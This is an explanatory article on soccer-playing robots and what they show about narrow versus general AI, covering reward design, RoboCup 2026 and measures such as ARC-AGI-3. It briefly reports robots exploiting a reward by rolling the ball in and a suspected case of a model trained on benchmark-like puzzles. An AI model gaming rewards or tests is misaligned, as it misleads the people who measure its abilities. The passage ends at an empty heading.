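# Soccer-playing robots and the limits of narrow AI: whether skill at one task extends to others

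## Soccer robots and the argument drawn from them

A soccer robot finds a ball, moves up to it and kicks it towards a goal without human control. University teams have built soccer robots since the 1990s as a test bed for robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2026 two teams of eleven two-legged robots played each other for the first time. People also cite the robots as evidence in arguments about how close AI is to human ability in general, because both their skill and its limits are easy to see.

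One example is the Booster T1, a humanoid robot from the Beijing company Booster Robotics that is about 1.2 metres tall, weighs about 30 kilograms and has a camera in its head. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to move the robot's joints so that it searches for a ball, chases it and shoots. They put the ball at set places on a field and gave the robot ten tries at each. It scored in about 80 to 90 per cent of tries from the front of the field and 60 to 70 per cent from the back. Starting 1.5 metres from the ball, it took about 1.5 seconds to kick, whichever way it had to turn. A rival team's rule-based program took about 5 seconds when the target was behind the robot. Tsinghua University's team, Hephaestus, used the network in two championships in 2025 and won both, scoring 76 goals and conceding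 11.

Even within soccer, the same network cannot dribble, trap the ball or pass to a plan. It takes no account of other players, because the ball and the goal are the only things on the field that reach its inputs. If the robot falls over, a separate learned routine has to get it up. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tsinghua Hephaestus 2026 Team Description Paper*, listed a "narrow range of skills" among the weaknesses of their own champion team. Outside soccer there is hardly anything to test, because the network has no input for a cup, a door or a spoken request.

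### How such a robot learns

A network like this is a *policy*, a function that turns what a robot senses into its next action. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (Xu, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes another policy, trained for the same model of robot. Fifty times a second, it takes in roughly the last second of readings, including joint angles, body tilt and the estimated positions of the ball and goal, and outputs a target position for each of 23 joints.

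A *reward* is a number that scores what has just happened. For kicking, Xu and colleagues used the speed of the ball in the direction of the goal, with a ceiling:

$$r = \min(6,\; v\cos\theta)$$

Here $v$ is the ball's speed in metres per second and $\theta$ is the angle between its path and the straight line to the goal. A ball rolling straight at the goal at 4 metres per second gives a reward of 4, one rolling at the same speed but 60 degrees off line gives 2, and one rolling away from the goal gives a negative reward. Without the ceiling, the policy could keep increasing its reward by kicking harder. Wang and colleagues combined many such terms. A fall had a weight of −1,000 and a goal a weight of 15, but bringing the ball closer to the goal had a weight of 500, so the policy got useful feedback long before it first scored.

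*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which a program adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The program tries slightly varied actions, compares the resulting reward with the reward it predicted, and changes the network so that actions that did better than predicted become more likely. A robot that falls over at first learns to walk to the ball and shoot. Nobody specifies how the leg should swing, although Wang and colleagues added a reward for movements that resemble recorded human ones.

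The early falls happen in a *simulator*, a program that computes how bodies move, collide and tip over. Thousands of copies of a robot can practise there at once without breaking. The physics is only roughly right, though. Röfer, Laue and colleagues had to work around faulty floor friction and collision checks between the ball and the soles of the robot's feet (*Team Description for RoboCup 2026*, 2026). Teams therefore randomly vary the simulated world (the weight of the ball, the grip of the floor, sudden shoves), hoping the real field will fall within the range. When Xu and colleagues put their policy on a physical T1, it succeeded in 66.7 per cent of trials, averaged over five arrangements of ball and goal.

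### RoboCup in 2026

RoboCup is a yearly international competition that began in 1997 with the aim of beating the human world champions at soccer by 2050. It also has leagues for disaster rescue, household service and industrial logistics, and a junior branch for children. For 2026, RoboCup merged two of its soccer competitions, the Humanoid League and the Standard Platform League. All teams in the latter had used the same robot. Under the new format, described in RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026), fully autonomous robots compete in three divisions by height and weight. The first tournament ran in Incheon, South Korea, from 30 June to 6 July 2026. The scores below come from RoboCup's *Results 2026* (2026) and the robot models from The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* (2026).

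| Division | Size limits | Champion | Final | Champion's robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 110 cm, 15 kg | Invic (Wuhan University) | 6–3 against Hamburg Bit-Bots | Booster K1 Air |
| Middle | 125 cm, 25 kg | B-Human (Bremen) | 6–0 against HTWK Robots (Leipzig) | Booster K1 |
| Large | 190 cm, 80 kg | Hephaestus (Tsinghua University) | 6–2 against CAU Mountain&Sea (China Agricultural University) | Booster T1 |

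The standard of play varied widely. B-Human won its eight matches by 73 goals to 3, while the four lowest-placed teams in the Large Division played four matches each and never scored. Hardware explains little of the spread in the Middle Division, where every team used the same robot, according to *Germany's Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen's Robots Are World Champions* (2026), from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which runs B-Human with the University of Bremen. Across all divisions, 38 of 59 teams used Booster robots, by the count in the manufacturer's own press release, AAP's *Booster Robotics' Humanoid Robots Claim All Championship Titles at RoboCup 2026* (2026). Teams that once spent years building a robot can now buy or borrow one and work on software instead.

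On 5 July, B-Human beat HTWK Robots 4–0 in the first match between two full teams of eleven humanoid robots. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the game "full-sized", which somewhat overstates its scale. The players were K1s, which are 95 centimetres tall according to Electronics For You (2026). The field measured 22 by 14 metres, less than a twentieth of the area of a normal pitch, and the match lasted one half.

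### Learned movements, written tactics

B-Human has published the fullest account of how such a team works. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of well over 100 components, only some of them produced by machine learning. One neural network, trained on labelled images, detects the ball and the other robots 60 times a second. The robots learned to walk, kick and stand up through reinforcement learning.

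People wrote most of the rest. Standard statistical filters estimate where the robot, its teammates and the ball are. Before the match, the programmers choose a set of formations and the conditions for switching between them, which depend on where the ball has been and how many players are available. The robots vote on the formation by wireless message. Each robot then works out who should stand where, using a procedure that minimizes the longest walk any robot has to make, then the second longest, and so on.

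The program also uses a formula to choose passes. For each teammate, it multiplies the estimated chance that a pass arrives by the estimated chance of a goal from that teammate's position. The robot passes to the teammate with the highest product unless a direct shot is more likely to score. Students and researchers wrote these rules for choosing whom to pass to, although the robots had learned how to kick. Electronics For You credited B-Human's passing in the eleven-a-side match to deep reinforcement learning, but the team's own paper contradicts this.

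B-Human's programmers also had to change the software for teams of eleven. The old method for assigning positions checked every possible arrangement, which with ten field players took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, far too slow for software that updates 60 times a second. The programmers replaced it with a known algorithm that runs roughly 7,000 times faster, and wrote a separate strategy for the larger team. No robot practised playing in a team of eleven. Hasselbring and colleagues liken the architecture to systems used in other RoboCup leagues more than 20 years ago, though they credit the 2026 victories to new walking and kicking skills as well as to the older team software.

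Written rules cover the cases that their programmers thought of. The kicker may not touch the ball again immediately after a free kick, so B-Human's programmers added a temporary penalty that makes another robot go for the ball (B-Human, *Change Log 2026*, 2026). The University of Texas team's free-kick code, however, kept trying to pass to a teammate when none was on the field (Davidson, *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026*, 2026).

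Hephaestus, the Large Division champion, had learned more of its ball play, but people also wrote the rules for when the learned part ran. In the 2025 matches that Wang and colleagues describe, a behaviour tree (a branching set of written conditions) switched the kicking policy on for one robot at a time, when the ball was near enough and the space in front was clear. It switched the policy off when the ball got away or time ran out. While the policy was off, a separate controller handled the robot's walking.

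All the Middle Division teams used motions trained with reinforcement learning, but DFKI notes that many took them ready-made from the manufacturer. Tilgner, Seering and colleagues were still planning in early 2026 to move beyond Booster's default walking (*HTWK Robots*, 2026). The practice of using hand-written heuristics to choose among learned sub-behaviours is a little older than these robots. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024) describes a team that used it to win a lower division of the Standard Platform League in 2024.

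### Why soccer

RoboCup's founders chose soccer just as computer chess was reaching its goal of beating the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in May 1997, the year of the first full RoboCup. Chess had been useful to AI as a *standard problem*, a shared task that lets researchers compare rival methods and easily measure progress. In *RoboCup*, Kitano, Asada and colleagues proposed soccer as a new standard problem, and RoboCup's *Objective* compares it with chess point by point.

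Unlike chess pieces, a soccer ball keeps moving while the robot's computer works, and the T1 receives its camera's estimate of the ball's position more than a tenth of a second late. The robot also lacks the complete information a chess player has, because it relies on a camera that jolts with each step. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the raw estimate of the ball's position was off by about 34 centimetres just before the kick, more than the length of the robot's foot. The policy used the past second of readings to cut the error to about 19 centimetres. When the researchers hid the ball for longer than 0.3 seconds shortly before a simulated kick, the robot failed to kick it at all in about 40 per cent of trials.

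Soccer also takes physical skill that chess doesn't, since a robot has to balance on one foot to kick while opponents bump into it. One program moves all sixteen chess pieces, but each soccer robot carries its own computer and has its own incomplete picture of the game. Teammates can share information by radio, up to 12,000 messages per team per match, but their opponents may act unpredictably. Li Lei, who runs a robot company in Hangzhou, told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a robot may already rival a professional at the single act of kicking a ball, but that a match requires countless rounds of observing and deciding (Chen, 2026, *科技盛会上的人形机器人“世界杯”*).

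According to RoboCup's statement of its aims, building a soccer robot "will not by itself generate significant social and economic impact". The founders hoped instead that the technologies people would have to invent along the way would be useful. Some of that has happened. Peter Stone, a computer scientist who has led RoboCup teams since the beginning, told ACM (2025) that the founders of Kiva Systems, the warehouse-robot company that Amazon bought, credit RoboCup with helping to inspire their designs.

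### Two opposed conclusions

Sceptics argue from soccer robots that general-purpose AI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, is far off. A soccer robot, they say, masters one task after long training and can do nothing else. In their view, progress in AI consists of such systems, each good at what it was trained for and useless elsewhere, and building more of them will not produce a single system that can take on whatever task comes along.

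Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same robots. In print, they usually put it mildly. Wang Kaile, a product manager at a China Mobile robotics centre whose robot took part in a penalty shoot-out in Shanghai, told Chen that as the technology behind robot soccer develops, robots should learn many more skills and move into ordinary homes. Wang and colleagues write that soccer "compresses a broad spectrum of essential robotic competencies into a single continuous task". The stronger argument starts from the fact that soccer takes sight, balance, timing, quick decisions and cooperation, all at once and against opponents who are trying to disrupt them. It concludes that a machine that can play soccer must already have most of what general ability requires, and so general-purpose AI must be close.

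## What makes a system narrow or general

Both arguments rely on the word "general", which researchers define in several ways, so the same machine can be general under one definition and narrow under another. The usual distinction is how many different tasks a system performs. A *narrow system* is a trained system that performs well on one task or a small family of tasks and has no useful ability at others. A *general system* is a single trained system that performs well on a wide range of tasks, or quickly learns new ones, including tasks its makers did not plan for.

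Wang and colleagues' kicking policy is clearly narrow by this standard. Other cases are harder to classify because the number of tasks depends on how we divide them. Even the kicking policy performs one task (scoring), three (finding the ball, chasing it and shooting), or hundreds, if each starting position of the ball counts as a separate task. The important measure is how much the tasks differ from each other, which a simple count leaves out.

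The definition of a general system also includes two alternatives, doing many things and learning new things, and AI researchers have long emphasized one or the other. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contrasts two early descriptions of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky described it as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. A paraphrase of John McCarthy's view describes it as getting machines to handle tasks that are new to them and for which nobody has prepared them. A soccer robot that can score goals fits only Minsky's description, because people prepared it for everything it does.

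### A weighted sum over all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, got around the choice of tasks by including every task that a computer could present. They started from an informal idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. A robot's policy is one example.
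- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, counted from its first action.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

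The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of each environment. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so ten more bits reduce it to about a thousandth. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

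A narrow system scores very badly on this formula. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, which gets a high reward in chess but little anywhere else. Chess also has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. They compare Deep Blue with a very basic learning program, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This program would be hopeless at chess, but it gets the higher score because it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. The same reasoning puts this program above a RoboCup champion. A soccer simulator needs a long program to handle bodies, friction and collisions, and in any other environment the kicking policy would keep issuing joint positions regardless of the reward.

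Nobody can calculate the formula's score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". The length of a description also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms would outscore it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still defines progress in AI as a rise in this hypothetical score.

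### How efficiently a system learns

Chollet objects to measuring skill at all, because a developer can reach any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. He imagines a program that stores an enormous table of situations, each with a suitable action, and responds to any new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough entries, it could master any video game without learning anything that helps with another. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play but handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, ordinary players took a few days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

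Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how little experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to become good at something it was not prepared for. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure. If two robots start with the same built-in knowledge, and one learns to take penalties in twenty tries while the other needs twenty million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure, even if they now score equally often.

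Chollet also describes degrees of *generalisation*, meaning good performance in situations that did not occur in training. Local generalisation covers new cases of a familiar task. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the makers did not foresee. His example is a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he knew of no examples except living things.

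Soccer policies generalise locally. The T1 can shoot from places where it never practised, but only because it practised from many similar ones in simulation. Hand-written rules add less generality than they seem to. B-Human's robots can handle a free kick they have never encountered because their programmers anticipated it. Under Chollet's stricter standard, *developer-aware generalisation*, only situations new to both the system and its developer count.

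A finished soccer policy does not learn on the field, so its learning efficiency is zero. The program that trained it learns, but needs thousands of simulated robots and a reward that people designed for one skill.

Some critics think Chollet's definition leaves too much out. One of the speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence can be reduced to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's own tests, which consist of abstract puzzles, may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

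### Grids and scorecards

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, another name for general-purpose AI), a grid meant to apply to existing products that separates how well a system performs from how widely. The performance levels, as summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, start at zero for things without any AI and rise through Emerging (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent (at least the median of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th percentile), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). The grid's two columns are narrow and general. According to the definitions reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), narrow systems handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general ones handle a wide range of non-physical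 tasks, including learning new skills.

A soccer robot belongs in the narrow column, but its level depends on the task. Li Lei has said that a robot may already rival a professional at a single kick, which would put it near the top. In a match against adults, the same robot would probably do worse than an unskilled person. Physical skill, however great, doesn't count toward a rating in the general column.

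Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, replaced the two columns with a score out of 100. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To test for it, they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human ability tests. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, and the researchers gave ten of them 10 points each. They then scored two of OpenAI's models:

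| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A soccer robot would score close to zero on the measure of general intelligence proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. It might earn a fraction of a point for reaction time, but a detector trained on balls and robots cannot caption a photograph or spot what is missing from it. The measure excludes motor skills and touch because it is meant to assess the mind rather than the quality of the body, so even a robot that could beat the human world champions would gain almost nothing for its skill at soccer.

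The main dispute about this score is over adding the results for separate abilities together. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for storing long-term memories. Its speed alone earns it 9 points, yet he doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that an average lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57 per cent, but its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, is zero.

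Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which lists human cognitive abilities. The paper criticizes existing tests for covering too few of them and for lacking solid comparisons with human performance.

### Where the definitions disagree

Soccer robots are narrow under all these definitions, but the definitions classify two imaginary machines differently. The first can do thousands of tasks that its makers trained it for, from translation to bookkeeping, but it never learns anything new. The second can do almost nothing at first, but it learns any task after a few tries.

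| Definition | Soccer robot | Many trained tasks, learns nothing new | Learns fast, can do little yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks performed | Narrow | General | Narrow so far |
| Legg and Hutter | Very low | Low, unless its tasks resemble a great many simple environments | High |
| Chollet | Very low | Very low | High |
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow | Performs widely, but fails at learning new skills | Fails at most tasks for now |
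| Hendrycks and colleagues | Close to 0% | At most 90%, with nothing for storing memories | Credit mainly for reasoning and memory |

Legg and Hutter's formula favours a fast learner because it counts reward over the agent's whole life in each environment, so a few clumsy early attempts barely lower the score. Hendrycks and colleagues give most of their points for things that an educated adult already knows or can do, so a fast learner would have to learn those things before it could score well on their tests.

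Which machine counts as "general" depends on what someone wants to know. A company choosing office software can reasonably count the tasks the software performs today. The ability to learn matters more for forecasting what a machine will do later, because a machine that learns new tasks by itself can take on work its makers never considered, while one without that ability has to be retrained first.

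Researchers also disagree about whether narrow and general are two kinds of system or points on a scale. Morris and colleagues' grid has only two columns, narrow and general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose graded levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) counts five such levels, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse they are. Chollet also describes general intelligence as a spectrum.

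The best argument for treating narrow and general systems as two distinct kinds is that handling new cases of a planned task seems fundamentally different from handling a task nobody planned for. Practicing shots from more positions will never teach a soccer robot to make coffee. But unplanned situations also differ in how far they are from a robot's training. For a robot trained on soccer, a heavier ball is a smaller change than a different sport, which is a smaller change than working in a kitchen.

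Humans are not fully general either. Chollet gives the example of planning a route through a set of points on a map. People are very good at finding a short route, but when asked for the longest one, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can also hardly reason about shapes in four dimensions. Narrow and general are therefore better understood as directions on a scale, and probably on more than one, since range and speed of learning need not increase together. The terms are still useful for clear cases such as a soccer robot, which is near the narrow end of every proposed scale.

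### AlphaZero and the difference between a method and a system

A series of game-playing programs from the company DeepMind is harder to classify as narrow or general. AlphaGo defeated a human world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and Morris and colleagues place it under "Virtuoso Narrow AI" in their grid. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself, but still used a peculiarity of Go, whose rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed that shortcut and applied the new program, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

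AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a neural network with random settings. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, the program explores 800 simulated continuations, spending more of them on moves that the network rates highly. It then chooses among the moves it explored most. When the game ends, training adjusts the network so that its estimate moves closer to the result and its move probabilities move closer to how often the search explored each move. The improved network then guides the next games.

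| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Layers in the network's input | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (after 3 days' training) |
| Wins, draws and losses in 100 games | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

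People had spent years hand-tuning programs like Stockfish and Elmo, the champion programs in chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues used almost the same AlphaZero settings for chess, shogi and Go, changing only the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the usual number of legal moves in each game.

AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues "trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game". The chess network could not take a Go position as input, because the boards differ in size and the inputs differ in format. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, also states that a network trained for shogi or chess cannot play Go well.

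MuZero went further than AlphaZero by learning to plan without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that plans by learning to predict the reward, the best next move and the likely final result. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. Again, each trained network played a single game. Even the version designed to need less practice used 200 million frames per Atari game, more than five weeks of continuous play at the console's normal speed.

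Whether AlphaZero is narrow or general depends on whether the name refers to the *learning method*, which is the procedure that produces a trained system, or to the *trained system* itself. AlphaZero's method was general across board games, but each network it produced was as narrow as Deep Blue. The same distinction applies to robot soccer. Researchers use reinforcement learning for many tasks unrelated to soccer, but a kicking policy trained with it can still only kick.

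People who argue about narrow AI can easily confuse how general a learning method is with how general the trained system is. Two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether AI is becoming general, if one is thinking of the three games AlphaZero's method learned and the other of the network it trained only for chess.

A general method still saves people from having to invent a new approach for every task, and AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at shogi within hours. But AlphaZero needs exact rules so that it can simulate games. MuZero doesn't, but it needs a numerical score and an enormous number of attempts. In both cases, people decided how to present the game to the network. Even the method does poorly by Chollet's measure, which counts the experience a system needs, not the hours. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, which would take a person playing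 ten games a day about 12,000 years. Chollet said in 2019 that he knew of no application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether one trained system can learn many games it has never seen, an ability AlphaZero's networks lacked. It is the latest in a series of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) that Chollet began in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

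The test consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player discovered earlier. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would not help much. They also checked that each game was new. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions, they considered the games too similar.

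The foundation published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 hidden for scoring, half for commercial models and half for its own competition. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

To set a human baseline, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had not seen before, ten people per game. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that some people solved each one, though many participants failed. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

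An AI system's score on a level depends on how its number of actions, $a$, compares with the human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system scores 1 per cent on a level if it takes 100 actions where people took 10, and 25 per cent if it takes twice as many as people. Extra credit for beating the human baseline is limited, and later levels count for more than early ones. Blind trial and error scores almost nothing, which follows from Chollet's idea that intelligence is learning from little experience.

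In March 2026 the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote as it played. OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With that software and the most reasoning time, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

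The 99.9 per cent is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because they remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize reports both scores because it believes a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions too. Both scores measure a model together with the software around it, so even the term "trained system" should be used with care.

The result is strong evidence that a single trained system can now learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, without instructions or retraining for each one. This ability separates general systems from narrow ones under Chollet's definition, and no soccer policy or AlphaZero network has any of it.

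Some of the jump may not reflect better learning, because companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' correct number codes for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the codes. The foundation has reported nothing similar about Astra, and it designed the hidden games to make such training less useful, but outsiders can't rule out that Astra was trained this way.

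The other doubt concerns the low scores in March. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rebuilt five of the public games as text, keeping the logic as close to the original as they could. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the hidden games, completed every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in efficiency. This suggests that part of the difficulty lay in reading the grids. The foundation had argued the opposite, because Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game when researchers gave it specially built software. But that software let the model analyse past frames with its own code, which may have helped it read them. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, so neither experiment shows how much of the early failure was a failure to learn.

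ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they are much simpler than the real world. Astra's notes only have to last for one game, so the test does not cover lasting memory, which was GPT-5's worst result on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. The games are also turn-based, and nothing on the grid changes until the player acts. A model can therefore take any amount of time over each move, whereas a soccer robot has to act while the ball is still rolling.

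## What one soccer-playing network learned

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind trained small humanoid robots to play one-on-one soccer. The paper lists every input, output and reward of the neural network that controls the robots, so the limits of a narrow system are easier to trace in this case than in RoboCup, where teams mix learned and hand-written parts.

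The robot is a Robotis OP3, which is 51 centimetres tall, weighs 3.5 kilograms and has 20 motorized joints. It plays on a pitch of 5 by 4 metres, with ramps around the edge that roll the ball back into play. The game has no teammates and leaves out most of RoboCup's rules.

### What goes in and what comes out

Both robots and the ball carry reflective markers, and 14 cameras around the pitch track them. This technique, *motion capture*, gives accurate positions that the robot could not easily work out with its own camera. Forty times a second, the network receives 267 numbers:

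| Input | How many numbers |
|---|---|
| Angles of the 20 joints at the last five steps | 100 |
| Commands sent to the joints at the last five steps | 100 |
| Acceleration, rotation and direction of gravity at the last five steps | 45 |
| The robot's own velocity at the last five steps | 10 |
| Positions of the ball, the opponent and the two goals | 8 |
| Velocities of the ball and the opponent | 4 |

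Only the last 12 numbers describe anything besides the robot. They give horizontal positions and velocities, so the network cannot tell a ball on the ground from one in the air.

The network outputs a target angle for each of the robot's 20 joints. Software smooths these commands by taking a weighted average, in which the new command counts for 20 per cent and the previous smoothed command for 80 per cent. A simple controller then drives each motor towards its target. The network has roughly 170,000 adjustable weights, so it is small enough to run on the robot's ordinary processor.

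### Two skills merged into one network

Training a network on the whole game from the start failed in two ways. When the reward depended only on goals scored and conceded, the robots never learned to stand up. They rolled over to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. When the researchers added a penalty for lying on the ground and small rewards for walking, the robots got up and then stood still. Getting up and playing were apparently too hard to learn at the same time by trial and error.

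Haarnoja and colleagues therefore trained two separate networks first. To train the one for getting up, they took three key poses for each starting position, on the front or back, from the manufacturer's hand-written routine. They rewarded the network for matching a target pose somewhere between these, and the target changed at random about every 1.5 seconds. After training, fixing the target at the standing pose made the robot get up.

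The other network learned to score. Each attempt began with its robot standing at a random place on the pitch and ended if the robot fell. The opponent ran on an untrained network, so it fell almost immediately and stayed down. The robot learned to walk, turn and kick because these led to goals, without separate training for any of them.

A third network then learned the full game, at first by copying the other two. In simplified form, training adjusted it to maximize

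$$(1-\lambda)\,Q - \lambda\,D$$

Here $Q$ is the reward the new network can expect from now on, and $D$ measures how far its choice of action differs from that of an earlier network, which is the scoring network if the robot is upright and the get-up network otherwise. The number $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, rises towards 1 while the expected reward is below a set threshold, and the new network mostly copies the earlier ones. Above the threshold, $\lambda$ falls to 0 and only the reward matters. The new network could therefore improve on both skills and learn to move smoothly from one to the other.

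In this stage the robot played against earlier copies of itself, which is called *self-play*. The program saved a copy at regular intervals and picked opponents at random from the oldest quarter of the copies, plus an untrained one, so opponents improved slowly. When the researchers used all the copies, training became unstable and the results were worse. They also trained a version directly against the six opponents used for evaluation, and it did slightly worse against those six than the version trained by self-play.

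The three networks together took about ten days of computing, during which the simulated robots played for the equivalent of two and a half years.

### What the network earned reward for

The reward at each step is a weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_k \alpha_k r_k$$

Each $r_k$ measures one thing about the current situation and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. For the full game, the terms were:

| Term | Weight |
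|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | 1,000 |
| Conceding a goal (penalty) | 1,000 |
| Moving towards an opponent less than a metre away (penalty) | 1 |
| Being on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal area (penalty) | 0.5 |
| Forward speed | 0.1 |
| Speed towards the ball | 0.05 |
| Upright posture | 0.02 |
| Strain on the knees (penalty) | 0.01 |

A robot walking forwards at half a metre per second earns 0.05 points per step for its speed, or 2 points per second. A goal earns 1,000 points, but the training program discounts future reward by 1 per cent per step, so a goal ten seconds away counts for only about 18 points now. Without the reward for forward speed, the scoring network learned nothing.

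Positive rewards do not count while the robot is on the ground, so rolling the ball in no longer earns a reward. The last two terms in the table exist because of the hardware. Under early policies, the robots kicked and ran so violently that they broke the gears in their knees. They also leaned forward to go faster, which worked in the simulator but often made the real robots fall.

### From the simulator to the pitch

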